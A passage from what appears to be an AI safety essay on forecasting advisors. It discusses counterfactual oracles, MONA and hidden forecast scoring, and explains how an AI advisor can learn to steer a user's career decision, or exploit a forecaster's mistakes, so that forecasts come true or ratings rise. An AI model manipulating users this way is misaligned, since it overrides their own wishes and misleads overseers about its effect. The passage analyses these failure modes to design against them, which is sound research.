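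The AI did not predict anything, and participants did not see a prediction before choosing. Hiding the forecast would not remove this kind of influence if the user knew that the advisor had made one. Suppose that knowledge alone raises the probability that she stays from 0.6 to 0.65. The counterfactual oracle would correctly learn to forecast 0.65 for erased episodes, with an average loss of 0.2275. It would have no incentive to cause the change, because every hidden answer would have the same effect. But its forecast would not describe what she would do if the advisor did not exist.

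A designer using a path-specific objective would therefore have to decide whether the default is a silent advisor or no advisor. Under MONA, the counsellor could read every word and still miss an effect that came from the user's beliefs about what the advisor can do. Labelling a forecast as a rough estimate might reduce that effect, but Naito and Shirado did not test this.

Experience weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. In another study, people played five rounds and learned the AI's prediction after each one. When the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, more of them began to do so, and its apparent accuracy rose from 48.5 to 69.3 percent although its rule never changed. A company that chooses forecasters by their accuracy in use could mistake such a change in its users for forecasting skill. In the final round, 30.6 percent still took one box, twice the share in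 the random groups of the second study.

In the box experiment, the prediction determined what people could earn, unlike in ordinary career advice. The two are more alike when somebody else acts on a forecast about the user. Hudson and Treutlein mention prediction markets on whether a particular person will find a romantic partner, where a low probability might put off potential partners by suggesting a hidden flaw. Similarly, an employer who reads that the user will probably leave could pass her over for promotion. She might then try to act like someone the advisor would expect to stay, even if nobody had shown her its forecast.

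### A forecaster that informs the overseer

A developer could use hidden scoring for forecasts and MONA for the advice. One model would write a message to the user, and a separate model would forecast what would happen if she received it. The counsellor would read this forecast before rating the message.

The forecast would be hidden from everyone in a randomly chosen 1 percent of consultations. The counsellor would rate the message without seeing the forecast, the user would still receive the message, and the outcome would be used to train the forecaster. With 1,000 consultations a day, this would provide the same 3,650 examples a year as before, but no user would go without advice. The forecaster would still learn little about kinds of messages that the advisor rarely sent.

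The incentive to steer can return, depending on how the counsellor uses the forecasts. If he rewards advice for making the user's future predictable, the warnings score highest, as they could when he relied on a prediction market. The advisor then learns to steer, even though the forecaster is perfectly honest and the training optimizes only one step ahead.

Relying on predicted satisfaction can cause the same problem. Suppose the user would rate her situation in December at 9 out of 10 if the warnings had stopped her from considering the other offers, and at 7 after a fair comparison. A counsellor who approves whichever advice leads to the higher rating brings back the incentive to change her wishes. The counsellor could remove much of that incentive by judging both futures against a statement the user wrote before the conversation, but, like any frozen default, this could hold her to wishes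 she had outgrown.

Forecasts are safer when they concern facts that the message cannot change, such as whether the new employer is likely to cut staff. The advisor can still benefit from the forecaster's mistakes if it finds wording that makes a weak option look strong.

The counsellor could also ask for the probability that the user stays if she reads the message and the probability that she stays if she doesn't. A gap of 0.35 would mean that the warnings have a powerful effect. He should not automatically reject such a message, because true news that the new employer is bankrupt might change her decision just as much. But he could demand evidence for any message with an effect that large.

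The developer must also train the two models separately, using the hidden score to update only the forecaster and the counsellor's ratings to update only the advisor. An erasure hides only the forecast, so the user still reads the advice. If one network produced both and the forecast score updated all of it, it could give warnings, forecast 0.95 and lose only 0.0475 in the erased episodes, and training would again reward steering.
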